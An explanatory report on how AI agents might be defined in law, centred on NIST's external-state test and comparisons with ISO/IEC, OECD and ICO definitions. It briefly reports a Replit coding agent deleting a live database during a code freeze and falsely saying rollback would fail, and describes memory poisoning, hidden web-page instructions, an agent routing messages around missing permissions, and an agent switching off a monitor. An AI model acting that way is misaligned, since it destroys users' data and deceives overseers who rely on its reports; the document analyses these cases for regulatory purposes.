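# Defining AI Agents by Their Effects on External State

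## What is an AI agent, and what does a legal definition of one have to do?

An AI agent, in the loosest current sense, is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching the web, editing files, sending email or buying goods. Companies sell agents for software development, customer service and research, and governments have begun to ask which rules should apply to them. Nobody has settled what the term covers. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the French data protection authority, notes that one OECD report lists around ten proposed definitions. *Mind The Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition.

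"AI agent" is hard to define partly because computer scientists used "agent" for robot vacuum cleaners and video-game characters long before language models existed. *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025) describes how separate research fields each adapted the word to their own needs, and warns that the resulting confusion will reach policy. The phrase "agentic AI" adds to the confusion because some bodies use it as a synonym for AI agents, while others use it only for several agents working in coordination.

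### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus an architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for input and output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. This distinction has already mattered in court. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, the court convicted an app's developers of producing obscene material because components they had added, not the underlying model, had elicited it.

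A scaffold turns a model into an agent by running it in a loop and connecting it to tools. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The scaffold, which is itself software, sends the model the request along with written descriptions of the tools available for reading files, editing files, and running commands. The model cannot open a file itself, so it produces a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. The scaffold carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model receives in the next round. The model may then request an edit, then a test run, then another edit if the test fails again. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

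Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, reduce this to a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing. They do not count a system without such a loop as an agent. They use "plans" to mean that an agent produces output people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and they make no claim about understanding or intent.

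*Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, makes a finer distinction between workflows and agents. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of steps in advance. For example, the model writes marketing copy and then translates it. In an agent, the model itself chooses the next step and the tool for it. A definition seems to need some such criterion in addition to a loop, because self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation all have loops too, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge.

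The scaffold also determines an agent's action space, which is everything the agent can reach through its tools, permissions and connections. Two agents built on the same model can therefore have very different action spaces. Osmond and Jego argue that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model running in a loop with permission to write to a database has a great deal. An agent with a large action space doesn't necessarily work more independently than one with a small one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) compares an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision to one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for guidance.

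### Chatbots, retrieval and agents

A plain chatbot answers in text, and the reader decides what to do next. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. The model writes its answer from those passages, and the user still receives text. With an agent, the scaffold carries out the actions the model specifies and includes the results in the model's next input.

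Chatbots often cause harm when someone acts on their output, for instance by deploying malicious code that a model has written, whereas *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that agents can cause harm directly, for instance by hacking a website. This is a good reason to treat the two differently in law, but it does not clearly separate them. Anthropic treats a model with retrieval, tools and memory as the ordinary building block of agentic systems, and notes that current models can write their own search queries. Retrieval can therefore be one fixed look-up or a long search that the model directs.

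Product names are no guide either. According to Darous's chronology, ChatGPT was only a language model when it was released in November 2022. It gained web browsing in March 2023 and, in June 2025, a standard protocol that let it work with a much broader range of outside applications. Its name stayed the same. Darous also observes that people use "conversational agent" for everything from the simplest chatbot to systems with access to third-party tools.

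### Four kinds of definition

Most proposed definitions rest on one or more of four properties.

- An effect-based definition turns on external state, the condition of everything outside the agent system, such as files, accounts, databases and machines. A system qualifies if it makes, or can make, lasting changes there.
- A capability-based definition turns on what a model or system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, gives the ability to manipulate the physical environment as an example.
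- An autonomy-based definition turns on how much a system does without human direction or approval. Feng and colleagues treat this as a design choice, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before each action.
- A definition by goal-directedness turns on how far the pursuit of an outcome explains the system's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* starts its description of agents here, with systems designed to pursue goals that users often state in ordinary language.

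Published definitions usually combine these properties. The OECD article *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent as a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them, works towards specific goals with "a degree of autonomy", and uses tools when the task requires them. If a legal text required all of these elements, the most demanding one would decide the hard cases and the others would have little effect. Each property is therefore worth examining separately, even though drafters seldom use one alone.

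### What a definition is for

LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terminology from a legal research institute, groups definitions of AI by whether they are meant for building AI, studying it or regulating it. For published definitions of agents, a related grouping is more useful, based on the consequences of a system meeting the definition.

Some definitions describe a field. The OECD, for example, says its definition is meant to make terminology more consistent. Vague phrases such as "a degree of autonomy" do little harm in such definitions because nobody's obligations depend on them.

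Other definitions set the scope of a document. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute, asked for comments on agent systems whose actions can affect external state. The only consequence of misreading that scope would have been an off-topic comment.

Once a system meets a statutory definition, somebody may have to test it, register it, keep records, arrange human oversight or face a penalty. LawAI notes that statutory definitions also set the limits of the enforcing agency's authority, so a poorly chosen term can undo the whole regulatory scheme. A definition that worked well in a survey or a call for comments may not work in a statute.

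The choice of definition can matter a great deal, as New York City found. In 2017 its council created a task force on the city's use of "automated decision systems". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), a policy research institute, one city agency objected that the task force's definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems should be subject to oversight.

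### Criteria for a regulatory definition

Schuett derived six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. He wrote about the term "artificial intelligence", but the requirements carry over easily to "AI agent". The table lists his "flexibility" requirement as "durability".

| Requirement | Meaning | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that the rule has no reason to cover | Proportionality |
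| Not under-inclusive | Takes in the cases that the rule exists to cover | Effectiveness |
| Precise | Gives a clear answer for any particular case | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine |
| Understandable | Follows ordinary usage, so that non-experts can apply it | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine |
| Practicable | Needs little effort, and only information that people typically have | Good legislative practice |
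| Durable | Rests on features that technical progress is unlikely to overturn | Good legislative practice |

LawAI also records a proposal that developers should be able to tell whether a model will fall under the rule before they deploy it, and ideally before they build it. Agents make this hard. Osmond and Jego describe a business that takes a freely downloadable model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The model's original developer may not know about either.

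The requirements conflict, and the clearest conflict is between precision and durability. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. A numerical threshold is about as precise as law gets, but ordinary progress in chips made this one outdated, and officials had to update it six times within a decade, as LawAI recounts.

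The EU's AI Act leaves "agent" undefined and instead defines "AI system" in broad, technology-neutral terms. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains this as a deliberate choice to avoid constant updating. An AI agent meets every element of that definition, but so do many systems that are not agents. Schuett judged similar wording, about systems that generate outputs influencing their environment, to be highly over-inclusive. He added that the 2021 draft of the Act narrowed its scope mainly through annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses.

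A precise test can still test for the wrong thing. Whether a machine can physically manipulate its surroundings is usually a yes-or-no question that a layperson can answer. But as Schuett points out, the answer is yes for both industrial robots and vending machines, which pose very different risks.

Drafters can narrow a definition to exclude vending machines, but a narrower definition can also miss things the rule should cover. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could put them in space without, strictly speaking, orbiting them. Schuett proposes combining several elements, such as a particular use and a particular technique, so that a rule matches the risk more closely. This reduces over-inclusion, but each added element is another fact for a regulator to establish and another way for a dangerous system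 to fall outside the definition.

Courts routinely interpret imprecise language, but Schuett argues that vagueness comes in degrees and that leaving the matter to judges only changes who must solve the problem. His argument is persuasive when a duty is burdensome, since a company should not need a lawsuit to learn whether it must comply. It is weaker when the duty is light, such as telling users that they are dealing with a machine, because a few needless notices do little harm.

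Even careful critics find the balance difficult. Osmond and Jego argue that official texts are too broad in some ways and too narrow in others, and that they wrongly treat autonomy as a matter of degree. But their own definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree. It works as a description, but an inspector would still need to know how much intervention counts as minimal.

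### Six test systems

Definitions that seem similar can classify the same product differently. The following six systems, with their set-ups held fixed, allow a direct comparison of the definitions.

- **Company document assistant.** An employee types a question. Software runs one search of the company's files and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer. The assistant cannot alter the files.
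- **Web research assistant.** A user sets a question, and the model runs searches and opens pages over many rounds, choosing each step from what it has found so far, before it writes a report. Its tools only retrieve: it cannot log in, submit forms or post anything.
- **Code-suggestion tool.** As a programmer types, a model proposes the next lines. Nothing enters the file until the programmer accepts the proposal.
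- **Coding agent.** A programmer describes a task. The model, through its scaffold, edits files, runs commands and reads the results, and continues until the tests pass or it reaches a limit.
- **Shopping agent.** A user names a product and a price limit. The model compares offers, places an order and pays with the user's stored card, without asking for a final confirmation.
- **Rule-based thermostat.** A device switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room reaches it. It contains no AI model and learns nothing.

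How a test case is set up matters more than what it is called. Schuett compares a virtual assistant that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays with one that can buy products, and finds that the risks clearly differ although both are assistants. A shopping agent that had to wait for its user to approve each payment would likewise be a different test case, even with the same model and tools. One product can also span several of the six test cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes Manus, a popular agent, as able to automate web search, software development and online purchases.

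## What does it mean to define an agent by its effects on external state?

On 8 January 2026, NIST published a request for information on protecting AI agents from hijacking and other attacks. Its background section describes agent systems as able to plan and take autonomous actions that "impact real-world systems or environments". In this description, a system consists of at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". A system may contain several sub-agents, and the request uses "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as other names for agent systems.

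NIST mentions external state later, when it limits the comments it wants. It asks for comments on the security of agent systems "capable of taking actions that affect external state", which it explains as "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It does not want material on chatbots or on retrieval-augmented generation "not orchestrated to act autonomously", unless that material bears directly on the security of agents.

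Read strictly, the external-state wording narrows a class that NIST had already described. The phrase "agents capable of changing external state" implies that some agents can't change it. NIST wasn't asking about systems without lasting effects, but it did not say that they aren't agents. The exclusion for retrieval doesn't quite match this limit. The web research assistant among the six test systems chooses its own searches, so it acts autonomously and the retrieval exclusion doesn't cover it. But it can't make lasting changes, so the external-state wording still leaves it out.

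The external-state wording is not a legal definition. NIST is not a regulator, as Cybersecurity Dive points out in its report on the comments, and its announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, says that the answers will inform voluntary guidelines. Voluntary guidelines can still acquire legal weight. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an overview of the comments for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) argue that a published NIST standard is likely to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases and to be used in government purchasing and insurance. Their argument is about finished standards, so the external-state wording would gain that weight only if NIST included it in one.

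### The test as a comparison

The wording implies a comparison between two versions of the same session. In one, the agent takes an action. In the other, it doesn't, and everything else stays the same. If the world outside the system ends up different, the action affected external state. Let E(t) be the condition of everything outside the system at time t, let T be the moment the session ends, and let d be how long a change has to last. An action affects external state if:

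*E(T + d) with the action ≠ E(T + d) without the action*

NIST doesn't spell the test out like this, but doing so helps to show what its wording leaves open.

Comparing the world before and after a session can misidentify an agent's effects, because the world also changes by itself. If a colleague edits a file while an agent is reading it, the comparison would wrongly count the edit as the agent's effect. It would also miss changes that the agent prevents. If an agent cancels a payment due that night, the account balance is the same before and after, but it would have been lower without the cancellation.

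Some of the six test systems are easy to classify by their effects. The shopping agent passes because it creates an order at a shop and a charge on the user's card, neither of which would otherwise exist. The company document assistant fails because it leaves the files exactly as they were. The thermostat is more awkward, but it passes because it burns fuel that would otherwise still be in the tank, which is a lasting change outside the device. NIST's description excludes it by requiring a generative model.

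Requiring an agent to use a generative model could make the definition outdated, because developers may one day build agents on something else. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis of a bill to define agentic AI, argues that definitions tied to the technical features of today's systems may become obsolete, and that drafters should describe a system's behaviour instead. An effect test follows that advice, but without the model requirement it would also count thermostats as agents.

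Defining an agent by its effects on external state leaves four questions open: where the system ends, how long a change must last, what counts as causing it, and whether the system must make the change or only be able to make it.

### Where the system ends

Coding agents often work in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that the operator can delete afterwards. If the sandbox is part of the system, nothing the agent does there affects external state, however many files it rewrites.

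NIST's texts suggest that a sandbox is external to the agent. The request defines an agent's environment as the place where its actions happen. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, NIST's August 2025 classification of agents' tools, which grew out of a workshop with about 140 experts, lists a sandboxed code interpreter among the tools for acting on the environment. Treating the sandbox as external causes few problems because the definition also requires changes to persist. Changes inside a sandbox that the operator deletes don't meet that requirement, but code moved from the sandbox to a live website does.

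Memory, such as the notes many agents save from one session to use in the next, is harder to classify. The 2025 classification groups it with the tools for reasoning rather than those for action, which suggests that it is inside the system. But Anthropic (2026), in its response to the request, describes an attacker who plants misleading content in a document that an agent reads during routine work. The agent saves the content as fact and acts on it long after any security scan of the document has finished. If memory is internal, the test doesn't count the saving, only the later act. This hardly matters for deciding whether a system is an agent, since the ability to perform the later act is enough, but it matters a lot for deciding when to check on one, because a check at the moment of action may come too late to reveal where the bad information came from.

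Sub-agents also raise the question of what counts as external. NIST counts them as part of the system, so a message from one sub-agent to another is internal, while a message to another company's agent is external. This works as long as the system's boundary is clear. A company that runs both an agent and the customer database the agent edits could describe the two as a single system, and then almost nothing would be external.

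A better rule might be that state is external if anyone other than the agent relies on it. A customer database would be external no matter who hosts it, and a scratch file would not. But an inspector would have to find out who relies on what, which is more work than reading a system diagram.

### How long a change must last

NIST doesn't say how long a change must last to be "persistent". A sent email is a lasting change, but a hotel booking that an agent makes and cancels ten minutes later may leave nothing behind. An agent that floods a website with requests can knock it offline for an hour without altering any of its files. That outage might not count as persistent, even though the request elsewhere lists availability among the things that a misbehaving model may threaten.

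A sensible reading of "persistent" is that a change persists if it would remain unless somebody undid it. A deleted file counts even if a backup exists. Persistence is different from irreversibility. The workshop behind NIST's tool classification listed whether an action has lingering or compounding effects separately from whether anyone can reverse it. The request also includes a question about how well developers can undo or roll back unwanted actions. If only irreversible changes counted, a company could take its coding agent outside the definition by keeping good backups.

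The test can also be too broad, because nearly every action leaves some trace. Web servers usually log each visit, and the log entry may last for years. If the test is applied literally, reading a web page would count as a change to external state, and every system with a search tool would pass.

The HTTP standard, which governs how browsers and servers communicate, calls a request "safe" if the sender neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. A request is still safe if the server logs it or charges an advertiser for a click, because the sender didn't ask for those changes. An effect test for agents needs a similar exclusion, but it can't exclude every change that nobody asked for, because many of the changes people worry about with agents are of that kind. Excluding only other people's routine record-keeping would be enough to deal with the logs.

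### What counts as causing the change

To identify an agent's effects, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had not acted and no one else had taken over. Suppose a shopping agent orders headphones that the user would otherwise have ordered by hand. If the comparison let the user place the order instead, the headphones would arrive either way, and the agent would seem to have changed nothing. Similarly, an agent that did all of a clerk's work exactly as the clerk would have done it would have no effects.

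Another difficulty arises when several agents work at once. If two agents are about to delete the same file, removing either agent doesn't prevent the deletion, so the comparison attributes it to neither. Removing both at once gives the right answer for the pair, but somebody then has to decide which agents to group together.

The definition is harder to apply when a system's effects depend on people. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without access to email that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The edit is small, and the user did grant access to the calendar, but the edit matters because a person reads it. If every effect that depended on a person's decision counted, a chatbot that persuaded somebody to resign would be changing external state, and almost every system would qualify as an agent. One workable limit is to count only what follows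 from a tool call without a further human decision. Under that rule, the calendar edit counts because it changes a record that other people use, but the resignation doesn't. The code-suggestion tool doesn't qualify either, because a programmer has to accept each proposal.

### Changes an agent makes and changes it could make

A definition that counted only actual changes would be a poor basis for any duty that has to apply before deployment, such as testing, because nobody could know in advance whether a system would qualify as an agent. If the coding agent spent an afternoon reading a program, found nothing wrong and edited nothing, it would not have been an agent that afternoon.

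NIST avoids this with the words "capable of", which make its test a hybrid. What matters is an effect, but a system qualifies by being able to produce one. In terms of the formula, it is enough that the agent's action space contains at least one action for which the two versions of the world would differ. Someone can then check the agent's tools and permissions before it runs. (How far "capable of" should stretch, for instance to tools that a user might connect later, becomes a serious matter once the words appear in a statute.)

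A list of tools can understate what an agent can do. The agent in the calendar example had no email tool, so an inspector reading the list might have wrongly concluded that it couldn't send messages. Even a complete list can miss the harm that matters. Anthropic describes an agent that is barred from a personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters. It could do this without being able to change anything, so this kind of harm is a separate objection to effect-based definitions.

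### Side effects and tool annotations

Programmers have sorted operations by their effects for decades. A function has a side effect if it does anything beyond returning a result. For example, a function that adds up an invoice has a side effect if it also charges the customer. In *Object-Oriented Software Construction* (1988), the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer turned this distinction into a design rule called command–query separation. A query returns information and changes nothing, and a command changes something and returns no information. Meyer let queries make hidden changes, such as storing a result to speed up the next answer, as long as no other part of the program could detect them. This resembles the idea that a change matters only if somebody else relies on what changed.

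*Agent Tools & Interoperability with MCP* (2025) makes the same split, between tools that let a model "know something" and those that let it "do something". NIST's finer 2025 classification grades tools by how much they can change and by whether the agent works with trusted or untrusted material, and gives an example agent system for each combination.

| | Read-only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
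| **Trusted environment** | Retrieval-augmented generation | Use of a particular application | Coding agent in a trusted code repository |
| **Untrusted environment** | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

In August 2025, NIST gave retrieval and deep research (long, model-directed searches of the web), both in the read-only column, as examples of agent systems. Five months later, the external-state wording left both out. This supports the narrow reading of the request, that NIST was choosing a topic for comments rather than redefining an agent.

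The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, has a more detailed scheme. Anthropic developed MCP and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. Developers can attach four annotations to a tool, and any they leave out take a cautious default.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not change its environment | False |
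| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things, rather than only add to them | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside things, such as websites | True |

The last three annotations go beyond NIST's test. A tool that adds a calendar entry and one that wipes a disk both change external state, but only the second is destructive. Idempotence matters because agents often retry after an error. Setting a price to $20 again does no harm, but repeating a $20 payment sends the money twice. The open-world annotation describes a tool's reach. The protocol's documentation lists web search as an open-world tool and memory as a closed one, which again suggests that memory is a special case.

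A regulator can't simply rely on these labels, because they are only hints. According to the protocol's documentation, they may not describe a tool's behaviour faithfully, and client software should not base decisions on annotations from servers it doesn't trust. A label can also go out of date. Anthropic notes that whoever runs a remotely hosted tool can change what it does after a user has approved it.

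Even an accurate label applies to a whole tool rather than a single call. A database tool that accepts any command can look up one record or delete all of them. Its builder has to label it for the worst case, so a user who asks for a warning before every destructive tool will also be warned about harmless look-ups. Permissions are better evidence, because an agent can't delete anything through a database account that has no right to delete, however the tool is labeled.

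### The Replit database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, which provides tools for building and running software, when the agent deleted a live database. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a *Fortune* report on the incident, based on Lemkin's social media posts. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems.

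This case is easy under the basic comparison, because the records would still exist if the agent had not issued the command. No one approved the command, so no human decision came between the tool call and the loss. But this result holds only under certain readings of the unsettled terms.

Whether an effect is external depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Replit supplied both the agent and the platform around it. If "the system" means everything Replit supplied, the agent may have deleted a database inside its own system and affected no external state. That would be absurd, which is a good reason to ask who relied on the database instead of who hosted it.

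The test also depends on how persistent a change must be. Lemkin later reported that he had recovered the data, although the agent had told him that a rollback wouldn't work. If only irreversible changes counted, the test would exclude one of the best-known agent accidents. If a change counts when it lasts until someone undoes it, the deletion qualifies, because somebody had to restore the records. The agent's false statement about the rollback is also a reason for caution about *Fortune*'s report that it "admitted" to panicking. A model can generate an explanation like that whether or not it matches what happened, so the record of the commands it ran is much better evidence.

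The freeze shows why "capable of" is useful. It evidently changed the agent's instructions but not its permissions, which still let it write to the live database. Someone who judged the agent by its instructions would have missed this and classed it as harmless during the freeze.

The effect test doesn't measure how serious a change is. Creating an empty text file in a shared folder and deleting a company's records both count as lasting external changes. NIST asks separately about human approval for "consequential actions", which requires a different kind of threshold.

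### What NIST has published since

Cybersecurity Dive reported that the request drew more than 930 submissions, and Wallsten and Oh Lam count over 80 of them as substantive. Respondents generally agreed that agents differ from both chatbots and ordinary software, but they seldom gave lasting change as the main reason. Wallsten and Oh Lam found a recurring combination of unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, persistent memory and autonomous action over many steps at machine speed. The remark closest to an effect test is one they quote from Boston Consulting Group, which said that the security question moves from what a model can generate to what a system is "permitted to execute".

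Others emphasise choice. CNAS, a national security think tank, contrasts software that executes predefined instructions with agents that "select their own actions". Anthropic describes agents as systems that can determine what actions to take "and then take them" in pursuit of a user's goals. It also suggests that the lack of a settled definition is in some ways healthy while developers are still trying out different designs.

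None of this amounts to a rejection of the external-state wording. The request asked about threats and safeguards, so respondents had no particular reason to dispute its scope. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) is an overview of the responses that NIST staff published in May 2026. Its abstract reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that existing cybersecurity practices need adapting, but doesn't mention how to define an agent.

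Most of NIST's other descriptions of agents do not mention external state. In February 2026, while the request was still open, NIST (2026) invited comments on a paper about agents' digital identities and described agents as software that uses data and algorithms "to autonomously perform tasks". Later that month, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) referred to agents "capable of autonomous actions". Both descriptions would cover the web research assistant.

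The most considered definition came in October, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, for organisations that train and test very capable agents. It defines agents as systems that can take in information and act autonomously on their surroundings "in service of a specified goal", which replaces the earlier reference to external state. It keeps the description of a generative model with scaffolding almost word for word, but now says that agents "typically" have these parts. *Key Practices* also uses "super intelligence" where earlier documents use "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order of 29 September that NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* cites for the change.

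This is probably because the guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. NIST, NSA and CISA say such an incident "may or may not affect an external party". If an agent switched off a monitor inside a laboratory's own test environment, that would be serious for the laboratory even if nothing outside changed. A definition that required external effects could exclude this case, depending on what counted as external.

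The guidance also separates whether an agent contributed to a change from whether it was the primary cause, a distinction the effect test does not make. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's action as instructed, so it is not the primary cause of a control incident. Under the effect test, the action still counts, because the change would not have happened without it. That seems right for a definition, because an agent that outsiders can trick into emptying an account can affect external state, whoever is to blame.

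NIST has not finalized its vocabulary. On 9 November 2026, it released a draft report on attacks against agentic systems, which includes a glossary of security terms and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

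## How do standards bodies and regulators' guidance define AI agents?

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the international standard vocabulary for AI, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. The standard, better known as ISO/IEC 22989, came out in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ISO and IEC, the two international standards bodies that publish it, intended it to support other standards and help people in the field communicate. Meeting the definition does not impose duties on anyone. The European standards bodies adopted the vocabulary in June 2023, and their members in 34 countries had to make it a national standard by the end of that year.

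### How much the ISO/IEC definition admits

The thermostat among the six test systems meets every part of this definition. It runs without an operator, senses the room's temperature, and switches the heating on or off to reach the set temperature. A reading that excluded the thermostat because a person chooses its goal would also exclude most of today's agents. The shopping agent's user, for example, chooses the product and the price limit.

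The rest of the entry describes an "automated" entity rather than an autonomous one, and it doesn't mention models, learning or inference. ISO/IEC defines AI systems in a separate entry as engineered systems that generate outputs such as content or decisions for "human-defined objectives". It does not define an AI agent as a kind of AI system, so a device that contains no AI can meet the literal definition of an AI agent.

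Tech Brew's *What is an AI agent* (2025) describes a complaint from nearly thirty years ago that a simple definition of "agent" was so broad that it included thermostats, bacteria and humans. In one common classification, a thermostat is a "simple reflex agent", while a robot vacuum cleaner that adjusts to its own model of its surroundings is a more advanced type. Such a broad class is useful to researchers who want to study thermostats and planning software with the same concepts, but much less useful to legislators.

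The ISO/IEC definition is harder to apply to software that only produces text. The web research assistant meets it fairly easily, because it responds to what it finds by running more searches, and the definition doesn't require lasting changes, whereas NIST's external-state wording does. For the code-suggestion tool, the answer depends on whether proposing a line of code is an action. The vocabulary elsewhere treats prediction, decision and action under separate headings, which suggests that producing an output isn't in itself an action. If it were, a chatbot's reply would also be an action, and the definition would cover nearly all interactive software.

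oneM2M, a standards body for connected devices, has applied the entry to current systems. Its account of agentic AI begins with the ISO/IEC definition and then adds a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks), reasoning over several steps, and calls to outside functions. These additions do most of the work of identifying the systems oneM2M has in mind.

ISO/IEC's corrected version of the vocabulary, from December 2025, keeps the same definition of "AI agent". ISO/IEC (2025) also put a draft amendment on generative AI to a vote between August and November of that year. The draft adds definitions of terms such as "large language model", "prompt" and "retrieval-augmented generation system", but none for agents, and it leaves the existing entry and the vocabulary's section on agents unchanged. It classes retrieval-augmented generation as a kind of generative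 AI system, which doesn't settle whether such a system can also be an agent. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), is planned for publication in March 2027.

A second amendment might deal with agents, but neither its title nor the project listing from DIN, the German standards institute, indicates its subject. The listing, *Information technology*, gives a start date of 26 October 2025 and assigns the work to the international group for foundational standards.

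### The OECD's comparison of definitions

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), a February working paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, identifies the features that others' definitions mention most often and maps them onto the OECD's existing definition of an AI system. More than 190 experts attended a workshop on it in November 2025. The review covered 18 sources, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is and the gaps no one*, a trade-press account of the paper.

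Under the OECD's definition, an AI system runs on a machine and infers how to turn its input into outputs that serve some objective, whether stated or only implied. Those outputs can affect physical or virtual surroundings, and systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. The working paper divides this definition into seven elements and records how often each appears in definitions of agents.

| Element of an AI system | How often it appears in definitions of AI agents |
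|---|---|
| Objectives | Prevalent (all 18 sources) |
| Outputs, typically actions | Prevalent (all 18 sources) |
| Autonomy | Prevalent |
| Influence on the environment | Frequent, but not universal |
| Adaptiveness | Frequent, but not universal |
| Inference | Frequent, though often only implied |
| Data and input | Occasional (4 of 18 sources) |

Influence on the environment is the element closest to NIST's external-state wording, but some definitions omit it, and the others don't necessarily require the influence to last. This suggests that an effect test would depart only modestly from common usage.

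How often a feature appears is a poor guide to what separates agents from other AI, because the seven elements counted come from the definition of an AI system. An ordinary spam filter has objectives and outputs too. The difference must lie in the form an element takes, most likely the form of the outputs. A spam filter outputs a label on a message, while an agent's outputs are typically actions. The elements also don't cover tools or repeated rounds of planning and acting, so the counts can't show how many sources consider those essential.

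The OECD uses a thermostat to distinguish autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, which a thermostat has. Agency also involves forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting a strategy, which a thermostat can't do. But the OECD doesn't require AI agents to have agency in this demanding sense. It asks for "a degree of autonomy" and expects them to adapt to changing inputs and contexts. If a thermostat doesn't qualify as an AI agent, it must be because it doesn't adapt in the required way, or because it infers nothing and so isn't an AI system.

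PPC Land reports that the paper also distinguishes four levels of "action autonomy". At the lowest, a system only makes recommendations and a person decides whether to act. At the second, it proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless someone stops it, and at the highest, it acts with no human involvement. The code-suggestion tool seems to belong at the lowest level. But a tool that only recommends doesn't act on its environment, so a system can be on the OECD's autonomy scale without being an AI agent under the OECD's own account.

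### One agent or several

The OECD generally uses "agentic AI" to mean something larger than an AI agent: a system of several coordinated agents that can divide up a task and pursue complex objectives over long periods. The OECD adds in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* that these systems are meant for more open-ended and less predictable environments and need minimal human supervision.

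These features don't always occur together. A single coding agent might work unsupervised for two days on an unfamiliar program, which fits the description except for the number of agents. Another might start two sub-agents to search a folder and finish in a minute. The first probably needs more oversight, even though only the second involves several coordinated agents. NIST avoids this problem by treating sub-agents as parts of one agent system and using the two terms as synonyms.

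Inria (2026), the French research institute for computer science, also treats coordination as central to agentic AI. It reviewed several definitions, including the OECD's, and found that all of them emphasise a level of autonomy in pursuing a goal, coordination among several agents, and a connection with their environment. Inria describes agentic AI in much the same way in a paper on business adoption for the G7 countries. Yet Darous, in his article for the French data protection authority, quotes another text in which Inria characterises agentic AI by autonomy in action, "rather than merely access to information". By that definition, a lone shopping agent would qualify as agentic AI, but a team of agents that only looks things up would not.

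Osmond and Jego consider the emphasis on several agents a plain mistake. They point out that one model with write access to a live database can do a great deal of damage, while several models that only message one another may have little effect on anything else. This is a convincing objection to measuring risk by the number of agents. It is a less convincing objection to the vocabulary, since the OECD has a separate term for a single agent and doesn't suggest that a single agent is harmless. This would become a problem if a legislator attached duties to "agentic AI" in the OECD's sense and assumed that the term also covered single agents.

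### Where regulators set the threshold

Data protection authorities can use a looser definition than a legislator could. As Darous notes, the main European laws on data protection and AI already apply to agents. The authorities' guidance mostly explains how existing duties apply to a new kind of product, so a company doesn't usually escape those duties by showing that its product isn't an agent.

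The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as quoted by Darous, counts any software as an agent if it can perform tasks "with varying levels of sophistication and autonomy". Any level of autonomy is enough, so the thermostat qualifies, as does most office software. The ICO describes agentic AI more narrowly, as language models or foundation models integrated with other tools. This description depends on how a system is built and doesn't require more than one agent. It may cover the company document assistant, which combines a language model with a search tool, although the model never chooses what to search for.

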